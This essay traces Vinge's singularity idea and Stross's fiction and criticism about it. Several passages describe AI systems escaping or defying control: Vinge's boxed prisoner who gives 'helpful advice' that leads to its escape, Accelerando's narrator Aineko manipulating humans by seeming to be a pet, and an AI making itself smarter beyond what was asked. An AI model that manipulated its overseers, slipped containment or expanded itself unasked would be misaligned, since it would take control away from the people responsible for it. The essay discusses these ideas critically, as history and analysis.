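# Charles Stross on Vernor Vinge and the origins of the singularity concept

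## Vinge's idea of a technological singularity, 1983 to 1993

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which superhuman intelligence, meaning minds that clearly exceed the best human ones, begins to drive progress. People cannot foresee what will happen beyond that point. The name comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he made his reputation with *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers in an early version of cyberspace. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) shared a Hugo Award, one of the field's main prizes.

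Charles Stross, born in Leeds in 1964, is a British novelist and former journalist. The SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* describes Vinge's singularity as the biggest influence on his career. His best-known treatment of it is the novel *Accelerando* (2005). Stross later argued that the event is unlikely, so Vinge's exact claims matter.

### The 1983 column

Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He first used it in print in January 1983, in a piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's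 *Singularity* reproduces the key passage and lists no earlier use.

Some reference pages misdate Vinge's column. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* places it in January 1993, the same year as his long essay. In his own list of his nonfiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dates the column to January 1983, a decade before the essay, and calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".

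Vinge explained in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that he took the metaphor partly from mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing there has to become infinite. He also drew on the idea from physics of a place where the rules change profoundly, so that whatever lies past it is harder to know. Many people misread the metaphor by picturing a graph that shoots off towards infinity, which is how the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains it.

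### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge set out the full case at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, opens by comparing the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. The cause will be the creation of superhuman intelligence, and he sees four ways to get there:

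- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people using them, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that one may reasonably regard the users themselves as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since all four would have to fail for the event not to happen. But the routes are less independent than this suggests, because by his own account the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware. He also bases his date largely on the improvement in hardware, which had followed a remarkably steady curve for decades.

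In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge predicts that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years (by 2023) and that the human era will end shortly after. In the body, he recalls the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, and so gives calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In notes for a talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept the same window but called the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, a weaker claim than the "will" of the 1993 abstract.

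Vinge expected the software for self-aware machines to take many false starts, and he concluded that such machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He reports that estimates of how far hardware was from matching the brain differed enormously at a workshop held in August 1992 by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the brain might be ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the day.

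If that last group was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and the world would have some very powerful machines that never woke up. In the 2005 talk, Vinge turned this worry into a mock law that the best software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under such a law, each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount of improvement in software, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in software.

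If one of the routes does work, progress speeds up because smarter minds are driving it, and those minds can create still smarter ones in even less time. Vinge supports this with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection tests each change on living animals, in real time. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Entities that could run such simulations much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals. Vinge describes the result as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

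This is the least developed part of the essay. Vinge has no model of the process and no estimate of how much harder each gain in intelligence would be than the one before, though that determines whether the process accelerates or stalls. He admits that he has only analogies for what the world would look like a month or two after the event, or even a day or two.

Vinge's conclusion that the future becomes unknowable rests more on the gap in intelligence than on the speed of change. If the minds making the decisions surpass ours, we cannot work out what they will decide. In a 2008 interview that Orban published after Vinge's death, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge compared humans to a goldfish that could not understand the two men's conversation. He also recalled that in 1982 Moravec had agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said he meant to "ride that curve"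 himself, and that the change would look smooth and perfectly clear to a participant. Vinge allowed that his claim about unintelligibility might be moot if people grew smarter along the way. The limit on prediction therefore applies to unimproved humans, and its strength depends partly on how much time they have to improve.

Vinge later called the two possibilities hard and soft takeoffs. In the 2005 talk, he described a hard takeoff as a transition that takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and comes without obvious warning. The term is also used more loosely for any jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within hours, days or weeks. A soft takeoff, or slow takeoff, lasts years or decades, and people may even disagree about when it began and ended. Vinge found reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but almost none in a hard one, which he likened to a natural disaster. The 1993 essay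 uses neither term, but its imagery ("perhaps in the blink of an eye") fits a hard takeoff. He told Orban that most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought so fast a change terribly unlikely. He thought it imaginable, and cited the Slammer computer worm, which as he remembered it had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world in about twenty minutes.

### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it or contain it

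"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, so a government that forbids such an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. He assumes that rivals cannot make a ban binding on one another, and does not examine cases in which states have managed something similar.

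Vinge then considers a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who accepted that superhuman minds were coming but thought people could confine them and safely use their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year of thought for every half minute outside. Given years of private time, Vinge says, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version Vinge published that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, the prisoner simply finds a way to escape.

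The prisoner in this story is only a fast-thinking human, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a different quality of mind. As an illustration, he doubts that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of doggy life. He complains that most speculation about superintelligence considers only the weak kind, although the strong kind is a better guide to the world after the singularity. If confinement fails against weak superhumanity, it can hardly work against the strong kind.

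The other safeguard is to build rules into the mind itself, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thinks rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and that people competing with one another would choose the more capable and more dangerous machine. He asserts this loss of capability without demonstrating it. Like his case against bans, this objection assumes that rivals cannot restrain themselves.

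Vinge wrote that the outcome could be "pretty bad", with human extinction one possibility. He thought it might be more frightening still for human-equivalent minds to be kept as components inside larger ones. Some of these minds would be very human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that we would regard as madness. People still control the starting point, and Vinge noted that even the largest avalanche has a small trigger, though he added that it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

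### Intelligence amplification

Vinge favoured intelligence amplification (IA), his term for raising human intelligence through close links between people and computers. He thought it was very likely much easier to achieve than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. IA adds to a working mind, while an AI project has to find out what a mind is and then build all of it. IA was also already under way in 1993, though most of the people doing it did not think of their work in those terms. Vinge guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence.

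Vinge's list of suggested projects included chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer, and decision-support software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving them answers. He also considered direct connections to the brain, and thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. He thought the internet was advancing faster than anything else on the list and might bring about the singularity first.

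Vinge preferred intelligence amplification (IA) to artificial intelligence and had hoped it would prove clearly safer, since it lets people take part in the change, but he reports that he could not show this. An early reviewer of the essay had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from nothing might be more benign. In 2005 Vinge still recommended IA because it could let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, and he wanted the research to be public and its benefits widely spread. By 2010 he was saying that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly.

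### What von Neumann and Good had said

Vinge credits two forerunners, the earlier of whom is the mathematician John von Neumann. His source is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir by von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam. In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gives no date. He also doesn't quote von Neumann or make clear which of them chose the word, so Vinge goes a little beyond his source when he writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity".

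The context of von Neumann's remark also differs considerably from Vinge's. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less and that humanity's interests might change. The passage does not mention machine intelligence. Vinge insisted on this difference. He wrote that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

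I. J. Good, a British statistician, came much closer. His 1965 paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

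Vinge's essay takes the idea of a runaway from Good, as Vinge acknowledges. But he disputes Good's word "docile", arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also extends the argument beyond machines to networks, amplified humans and biology, changes the date, and makes the loss of foresight the defining feature.

Vinge seems to have reached the idea largely on his own and looked for precursors afterwards. His story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, appeared in 1966, and he told Blaschke that its ending touched on how radically things might change. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he connects his search for precursors with the NASA talk. He did know of some of Good's thinking earlier, since a note in the 1993 essay mentions hearing in the 1960s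 of another of Good's ideas, a "Meta-Golden Rule" on treating one's inferiors as one would wish one's superiors to treat oneself.

### The opaque wall

Vinge suggests that science fiction writers may have felt the first concrete effect of all this. Writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to stay faithful to known science, work out in detail what technology may do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their grandest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Even an empire of a few planets now seemed the business of posthuman beings, as a galactic empire once had.

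Vinge had been making this complaint for a decade. In the *Omni* column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers" and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He had run into the problem earlier, when the editor John W. Campbell turned down a story about a superhumanly intelligent person, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

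Vinge's own novels avoid depicting the singularity directly. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the crucial period in suspended time and emerge to find that the rest of humanity has left Earth. *A Fire Upon the Deep* divides the galaxy into zones whose physical laws limit how intelligent anything can become, a device Vinge described to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress". Stross tried to narrate the transition itself in *Accelerando*, through characters who, according to the SF Encyclopedia, keep their essential humanity and watch the largest changes from outside.

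## From the Extropians mailing list to Accelerando, 1993 to 2005

In the 1990s, much of the argument over Vinge's idea took place on the mailing list of the Extropians. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Stross was on the list and first met the novelist Ken MacLeod through it. Lebkowsky (2003) hosted a public interview with Stross, *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, on the WELL, an early online community. One participant said he had enjoyed the parody of the Extropians in Stross's new novel. Stross replied that he would have to call himself a "fellow-traveller". He had no argument with the Extropians' goals and principles, but he found some of their proposed methods dubious and did not accept the complete package.

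### The 1998 debate and Stross's doubts about uploading

The list's most organised attempt to test Vinge's idea came in September 1998. Robin Hanson, who then worked on health policy at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one claim properly. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explains that he invited 34 people to comment, among them I. J. Good and Hans Moravec. Stross was not on the list of invitees. Thirteen people sent comments, Vinge answered them, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks. In his answers, Vinge reduced his claim to two propositions:

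1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality.
2. Superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than past advances.

This is much weaker than the 1993 essay. It does not mention the end of the human era, and "less understandable" has replaced "unknowable". Vinge said his intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had no decisive argument for it. He had also come to see more merit in a milder version, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person's but draws on vast processing outside its awareness. Such a being would be much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

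On 7 September Hanson accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. Nine days later Hanson gave up on a focused debate, complaining that the concept seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing and speed were not part of the concept, and Vinge would not defend them. The complaint is mostly fair, though the concept's looseness was useful to a novelist. Vinge stressed that his two propositions did not restrict what a posthuman world would look like.

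Stross took the scenario seriously but questioned parts of it. In November 1999 the list was arguing about whether uploaded minds, once superintelligent, would turn on everyone else. Stross (1999), in *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, objected that nobody yet knew whether mind uploading (copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer) was possible. If each neuron does much of its computing internally, in its skeleton of microtubules, and researchers see only the signal that comes out, estimates of the brain's complexity could be too low by ten or twelve orders of magnitude. Some people at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described had a similar suspicion. By itself this is an argument for delay, since forty doublings of hardware make up a factor of a trillion, which would take sixty years if hardware kept doubling every eighteen months.

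Stross's other objection was that superintelligences would at first have no motive to compete with people for resources. If Moravec was right about how much computing a human mind needs, there would initially be more than enough "computronium", meaning matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Superintelligences would start to compete with people only after they had grown enormously, and converting a solar system takes time. Stross therefore expected a period, perhaps of many years, between the first uploads and any conflict. He had already written the first story of *Accelerando*, and much of that novel is about how such a period ends.

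### Singularity Sky

Stross wrote his first published novel, *Singularity Sky*, in 1995 and 1996, according to the memoir excerpted in Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009). In 1998 he sent it to the publisher Tor, where it sat on an editor's desk for eighteen months. Ace published it in 2003.

The novel sets a rigidly hierarchical society, the New Republic, against a visiting entity called the Festival, which showers one of the Republic's planets with self-replicating machines that can make almost anything. Stross said on the WELL that the machines brought brief wealth along with "headaches and atrocities", and that most people drifted back to what they knew.

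Stross said that the Eschaton, the superhuman intelligence with godlike powers in *Singularity Sky*, served two purposes. It lets ships travel faster than light without the disruption of cause and effect that relativity would otherwise lead one to expect. It is also a "tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity", which he saw as an obstacle for any writer of space opera. This is the problem Vinge had described as an opaque wall: a far-future story about recognisable people needs some reason why superhuman minds have not replaced them. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* the reason is physics, while in *Singularity Sky* the Eschaton already exists but leaves human societies standing for its own purposes. Stross did not think this explanation very plausible.

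He also doubted that the singularity was the only obstacle to predicting the future. He told the WELL that even someone who thinks AI is impossible has trouble extrapolating twenty years ahead, because Western culture no longer has a single mainstream to extrapolate from. He expected a computer scientist from 1960 to grasp the design of a mobile phone but not its social effects. The science fiction of the 1970s had almost entirely failed to anticipate the personal computer, and he had no idea what writers in his own decade were failing to anticipate.

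In the same interview Stross questioned intelligence amplification (IA), which he credited to "Dr Vinge". He thought it could change everything, but first people would need to know what intelligence is, or at least how to improve it in areas where they are not already good. For example, he said Google and a laptop made him better at certain kinds of research but didn't help him use a lathe or a sewing machine. Another participant objected that Google amplifies knowledge rather than intelligence. Stross answered that someone who can connect more pieces of knowledge can also draw more inferences from them.

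Stross's example counts against Vinge's claim that IA is easier than AI, since a tool made without an understanding of intelligence may help only with the tasks it happens to fit. But Vinge could reasonably reply that amplifying one narrow skill might be enough, if the skill is designing better computers.

### How Stross came to write Accelerando

*Accelerando* opens with "Lobsters", which Stross wrote in 1998. *Asimov's Science Fiction* printed that story in June 2001 and eight more by December 2004 (Stross, *Accelerando*, 2005). "Lobsters" was nominated for both the Hugo and the Nebula, according to the science fiction trade magazine *Locus*. The nine stories became the book's chapters, grouped in three parts: "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity". The book took Stross five years.

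Manfred Macx, the hero of "Lobsters", wanders around Amsterdam inventing business ideas and giving them away. Strangers get rich and repay him in favours, so he hardly needs money. An AI with a thick Russian accent phones him and asks for help defecting. It turns out to be a group of uploaded lobsters who want to get away from humanity.

Manfred believes in the singularity. His former fiancée Pamela, who works for the US tax authorities, calls it "a chimera, like Y2K" and says it does nothing to reduce the budget deficit. Stross gives her a proper argument, and at this point in the book Manfred has no good answer to it.

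Vinge's influence on the book is plain, but Stross's working life also shaped it. He qualified as a pharmacist, retrained in computer science in 1989–90, spent about four years as a technical author and then joined a succession of internet start-ups. He was the first programmer at the last of these, Datacash, and left two months after it went public. He lost his next job in the crash of early 2000, before he had started it. He had been writing a Linux column for the magazine *Computer Shopper* since 1998, and he turned to freelance journalism full time. He told the WELL that over that decade he had combined ideas from biology and computing, which suits a story about lobsters copied neuron by neuron into software.

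Stross's start-up years and Linux column clearly influenced the plot of Accelerando. Manfred signs his patents over to a foundation in the style of the free-software movement. In chapter 2, Stross gives him a web of companies that own one another and run on rules written in the programming language Python. By chapter 6, self-aware corporations have displaced humanity. Vinge's closest parallel is his second route to superhuman intelligence, in which a computer network and its users wake up, but that route doesn't involve company law.

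In 2004, Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* presented Stross as the new kind of guide that a future like Vinge's needed. Stross gives more of the credit to the period. In May 2026, he wrote on Hacker News, as cstross, that the direction of things "was obvious in the late 90s".

### The clock and the dismantled planets

Stross measures progress in the novel by computing power per unit of mass, a device he said on the WELL that he "stole" from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In chapter 1, fifty thousand babies are born each day. Factories make a quarter of a million processors a day, each with about a tenth of the computing power in the lowest estimate for a human brain. That equals twenty-five thousand new brains, half the number of births, so the factories' daily output would have to double to match. The narrator expects it to exceed the births in fourteen months.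 Chapter 2 takes place three years later, and the crossover is still ten months away.

The unit from then on is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Babies and microprocessors each add 10²³ MIPS a day. The narrator calls one MIPS per gram of planetary matter the "critical" threshold and puts the singularity just after it. The planets have a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ grams, so the threshold is 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS. At the current rate of chip production, reaching it would take some 55,000 years. The narrator expects it in about eleven, which is possible only if output doubles roughly every eight months. That is consistent with the doubling time given in Chapter 4, twenty million seconds, which is between seven and eight months.

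The figures for later decades come from news-bulletin passages between the scenes. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, collects them. In each row of the table, one number comes from the narrator and the other from the mass of the planets.

| Point in the novel | Total computing power (MIPS) | MIPS per gram |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold, as forecast in chapter 2 (2010s) | 2 × 10³⁰ | 1 |
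| Chapter 4 (2030s) | 10³³ | 500 |
| Start of chapter 5 (2040s) | 2 × 10³³ | 1,000 |
| Chapter 5, after the fastest change | 10⁴² | 5 × 10¹¹ |

The narrator of chapter 2 calls the singularity "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless". This is Vinge's limit on foresight, but the trigger is the total amount of computation rather than a mind that surpasses ours. The clock doesn't measure how that computation is organised, so the total can pass the threshold before any such mind exists. Stross partly concedes this in chapter 4, where the solar system has passed the threshold and is "still pretty dumb".

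Growth nearly stops between chapters 4 and 5 because most of the remaining matter is out of reach beneath the planets' crusts. Further growth requires taking the planets apart, which Manfred proposes in chapter 1. He would start with the Moon and Mars and turn them into a "Matrioshka brain", a nest of computing shells around the sun in which each layer runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

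In Accelerando, Mercury is the first planet to be dismantled. By chapter 8 Venus, Mars and the asteroids have been dismantled too, and Earth is next. The gas giants will take thousands of years, according to an estimate in chapter 7. The posthumans who do most of the dismantling, the "Vile Offspring", have replaced capitalism with a system called Economics 2.0. Nobody can fully take part in it without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery".

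Vinge's name appears in chapter 8, in a leaflet of frequently asked questions for new arrivals on Saturn. Its readers have been "resimulated", or reconstructed from historical records, by superhuman minds that then threw them out. The leaflet says that the resimulated all have suspicious gaps in their memories and know nothing of the singularity, for which it gives the cross-reference "see: Turing Oracle, Vinge catastrophe". It never defines "Vinge catastrophe".

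In September 2004 Stross applied a similar thought to himself in a post to the Extropians' list. His reasoning recalls Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that, on certain assumptions, we probably live inside a computer simulation. Stross wrote that we seem to be living close to a singularity, and that simulations of ancestors may follow it, so we are probably in one of those simulations. This would also explain why old memories are hazy, he argued, because the simulators had poorer records of those years and filled them in with guesswork. He asked someone to find the holes in this reasoning before he went mad.

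Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied in *Timeshifting* (2004) that competent simulators would stop their subjects from noticing any gaps, and that ordinary neurology explains hazy memories anyway. This rebuts the evidence from memory but doesn't address the rest of the argument, which depends on whether a singularity is near.

### Minds beyond understanding

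Vinge told the commentators in 1998 that he had built the zones of *A Fire Upon the Deep* as a playing field for trying out different possibilities. In the Slow Zone, technical progress levels off within a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". Superhuman minds, the Powers, live in regions with different physics and mostly leave lesser beings alone. The plot begins when a human expedition accidentally revives a malign Power from an ancient archive. Readers see what it does mainly through the people and aliens it threatens.

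Stross describes the change decade by decade, as it happens, but his fast minds are as closed to the reader as Vinge's. The narrator explains that an outsider cannot know what goes on among them, because they do far more computation than any observer could take in. Stross offers comparisons instead. A tapeworm has about a thousand neurons and a human about a hundred billion, and by chapter 8 the narrator is addressing the reader as "little tapeworm".

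Stross also keeps his main characters away from the period of fastest change. Manfred's daughter Amber and her crew spend those years as uploads aboard a starship the size of a Coke can. In chapter 6 their launch lasers shut down without warning, stranding them three light-years from home. Vinge did something similar in *Marooned in Realtime*, whose characters sit out the same period in suspended time. Another copy of Amber stays behind near Jupiter and lives through the change. The narrator remarks that nobody can tell whether she ever thinks of her twin on the ship. The human story then moves to balloons in Saturn's atmosphere, and finally to colonies around a brown dwarf, an object too small to shine as a star.

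A commenter on the LessWrong post draws a different contrast. In *Accelerando*, a huge supply of computing power carries a whole society past human understanding. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, an algorithm does it, and nothing can stop the result once somebody runs the program. The second scenario is much closer to a hard takeoff.

### Is it a benign takeoff?

In his 2005 talk, Vinge lists *Accelerando* under soft takeoff, next to works by Kurzweil and Moravec. The novel fits his definition very well, including the uncertain dates. One passage in chapter 8 opens at "singularity plus one gigasecond", which is about 32 years, and the narrator adds that nobody is sure when a singularity happened, or whether one did. But Vinge cites only Kurzweil and Moravec to support his hopes for a soft takeoff.

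The LessWrong post treats the novel as a fairly benign future in which rival powers keep each other in check and something like an economy continues. The bulletins offer some support for this reading. Eight out of ten living humans join in the great change, and in the last chapter the narrator finds human life around the brown dwarf "endlessly varied". But the post questions whether people could survive at all, since a single expansionist posthuman faction would be enough to overrun them.

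The novel's explanation, as a commenter recalls it, is that the inner economy changes so fast that leaving it even briefly is nearly suicidal, and a probe to another star would pay off only after that economy had changed beyond recognition. The commenter is not convinced, because a chain of short contracts, each valued by the next, could give a distant claim some value today. That objection seems right, and it means the survivors in *Accelerando* survive largely because Stross wrote it that way.

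Stross replied in the comments that *Accelerando* was "a lot less optimistic" than that. He said the narrator is Aineko, Manfred's robot cat, an AI that has learned that people are easier to manipulate if it looks like a pet. Aineko is not benevolent, and the human "survivors" of the last chapter are simulations that it runs for its own reasons. In the Hacker News thread of May 2026, he told readers never to let anyone call the book techno-optimistic or pro-AI. He wrote that by the end the entire human species is extinct, surviving only as simulations or memories in "something arguably not alive".

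The bulletins do not make clear who is narrating, and the LessWrong post had deliberately cut most of the human plot. If Stross is right about Aineko, the cheerful lines about human life come from a manipulator. He seems to overstate how much of humanity is dead by chapter 8. He says most of it is, but according to a bulletin in that chapter there are still at least six billion people, and most of those with physical bodies live on Earth. His gloomier reading does not depend on his claim about Aineko, though. The narrator says in chapter 6 that humanity has made itself obsolete and that Matrioshka brains are "intrinsically hostile environments for fleshy life", and by chapter 9 Earth is gone.

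The takeoff in *Accelerando* is soft in Vinge's sense, but it still goes very badly for people. Stross's characters have about seventy years, and by the end they seriously debate only how far and how fast to run.

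## Stross's case against Vinge's forecast, 2007 to 2011, and how it has held up

Two years after *Accelerando* appeared, Vinge (2007) asked in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* what would follow if his own forecast were wrong. He supposes that nobody ever works out how to write the necessary software. Projects meant to exploit faster hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures. Demand for better chips then drops, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, fails even though there may be no physical barrier in sight. Vinge calls this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictures nerds in old people's homes in 2040, still asking where the singularity is.

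Vinge sketched three futures that might follow if the singularity did not happen. In the first, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns, which he thought could very plausibly end civilisation. In the second, the population falls gently and everyone becomes well off. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the second, civilisation repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. He still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

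In Vinge's account of failure, people want thinking machines and can't build them. Stross came to argue that people would mostly not want them.

Stross first distanced himself from the singularity by complaining about other writers. In March 2008 he put AI and the singularity in the same class as faster-than-light travel and "elves at the bottom of the garden". He said in Locus' *Charles Stross* (2008) that science fiction takes all of these for granted, but "it's still speculative". He had just published *Halting State*, a near-future crime novel in which only one gadget was not already possible or in production.

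That June he gave an interview to Damien G. Walter of *The Guardian*, announced in Orbit Books' *Charles Stross talks to The Guardian* (2008). By then the singularity was "old hat" to him. Canavan's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2008) quotes Stross as saying that "extra cruft" had built up around Vinge's idea and that many writers had misunderstood it. Together with nanotechnology, he says, it had become a substitute for "magic pixie dust that could do anything". These remarks do not address Vinge's own argument.

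### The 2011 essay

Stross addressed the argument itself in a June 2011 blog post, summarizing his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He wrote it to correct readers of *Accelerando* who kept emailing him on the assumption that he was a zealot for the singularity. CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces the post with readers' comments.

The long version is more careful. Stross says he cannot prove that there will be no hard takeoff, that mind uploading won't work, or that we are not living in a simulation. Any such proof would have to show that something very complex, which hardly anyone has tried, is impossible. He offers guesses about likelihood instead. His main argument runs as follows:

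1. "Vernor's program" reaches superhuman intelligence step by step, by way of human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence emerges from human physiology, and it survived evolution because it helped primates survive.
3. Whatever helped primates is of little use to a machine, or to people who have paid for a machine and want work out of it.
4. Developers will therefore leave out the inconvenient parts of a human mind, including motivations of its own.
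5. Societies may also restrict research on conscious machines, for ethical reasons.

Human-equivalent AI is therefore unlikely, and so is anything that depends on it.

Stross starts from a narrower idea of the singularity than Vinge did. Vinge's 1993 essay gave four routes to superhuman intelligence, and the one he favoured, intelligence amplification (IA), starts from people. Stross deals with the machine route and, separately, with uploading. One commenter objected that a hard takeoff is only one version of the singularity, and that Vinge's version would cover any notably superhuman intelligence, even a purely biological one. Another, a biologist, thought IA was the only kind of singularity that could happen, and pointed to a new implant that had improved learning in rodents. Even if the rest of Stross's argument is sound, it does not rule out IA or a purely biological route.

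On physiology and evolution, a commenter wrote that Stross had considered only whether self-improving AI was possible "based on a human template", and not whether it was possible at all. This is the most damaging reply. We can infer from the origins of human intelligence what a copy of it would be like, but a machine need not be a copy. The commenter shared some of Stross's doubts, and suspected that a mind would find it incredibly hard to raise its own intelligence quickly without breaking itself, especially with no smarter model to work from. In a reply that appears to be his, Stross agreed and added that evolution might have tuned the brain so closely to running "a shaved plains ape" that nobody could easily tweak it.

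The essay's central claim is about what buyers want, and Stross argues it mostly through examples. He wants computers that understand his language and take hints. He doesn't want a self-driving car that argues about the destination, a robot housekeeper that spends its time watching sport on television, or an abandoned software project that sues him for maintenance.

A commenter signing as Simon distrusted any argument of the form "nobody will want to build an X". He said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build such a machine tomorrow if they could. If it is possible and humans are clever enough, he wrote, "then it will be done, eventually". Vinge had reached the same conclusion from competition between states and companies, but Simon's argument requires only one determined enthusiast. It doesn't quite refute Stross, who was talking about his own lifetime. Naam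 supported Stross's premise in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a post that first ran on Stross's blog, arguing that very little work on strong AI was happening because of a lack of incentives.

Stross tends to treat consciousness, a will of one's own and human-level ability as going together, but several commenters argued that they can be separated. One noted that the traditional answer to Stross would be that useful abilities such as understanding language, driving or playing chess require consciousness. He thought this looked less and less likely, since machines could already do half the things on the list without it. Another expected super-intelligent AIs with no consciousness. Such machines would suit Stross's buyers and still bring about Vinge's singularity.

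For his ethical premise, Stross asks whether shutting down a conscious program is murder, and whether it is genocide to breed software towards consciousness by killing off the failures. He calls these questions "huge show-stoppers" and suggests that governments might regulate such research as tightly as destructive research on human embryos. One reader replied only, "Meanwhile, in China..." Another thought that any organisation rich enough to build an AI would treat ethics as public relations and produce a dozen studies proving that its product was not conscious. Both readers assume, as Vinge does in his case against bans, that rivals will not hold back together.

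### The serving hand

Stross also proposes a design for the machines he does expect, which he took from the novelist Karl Schroeder and used in his own novel *Rule 34*. Consciousness seems to be a way of modelling the internal states of a body, normally one's own. But some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an outside object. If the sense of identity can shift like this, engineers could build an AI that projects its sense of self onto its user. It would perceive the user's needs as its own and have no competing self to protect.

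Such an AI might harm its user by accident, but Stross thinks it would be no more likely to turn on the user deliberately than people are to shoot themselves. He also thinks it would no more try to make itself smarter than your right hand is likely to "grow a motorcycle" and ride off without you. A commenter pointed out that suicide is not rare. The hand comparison has a bigger problem, because hands don't plan. Another commenter wrote that a smart AI would work out intermediate goals from its final ones, and an AI devoted to its user could easily conclude that becoming more capable would help it serve the user better.

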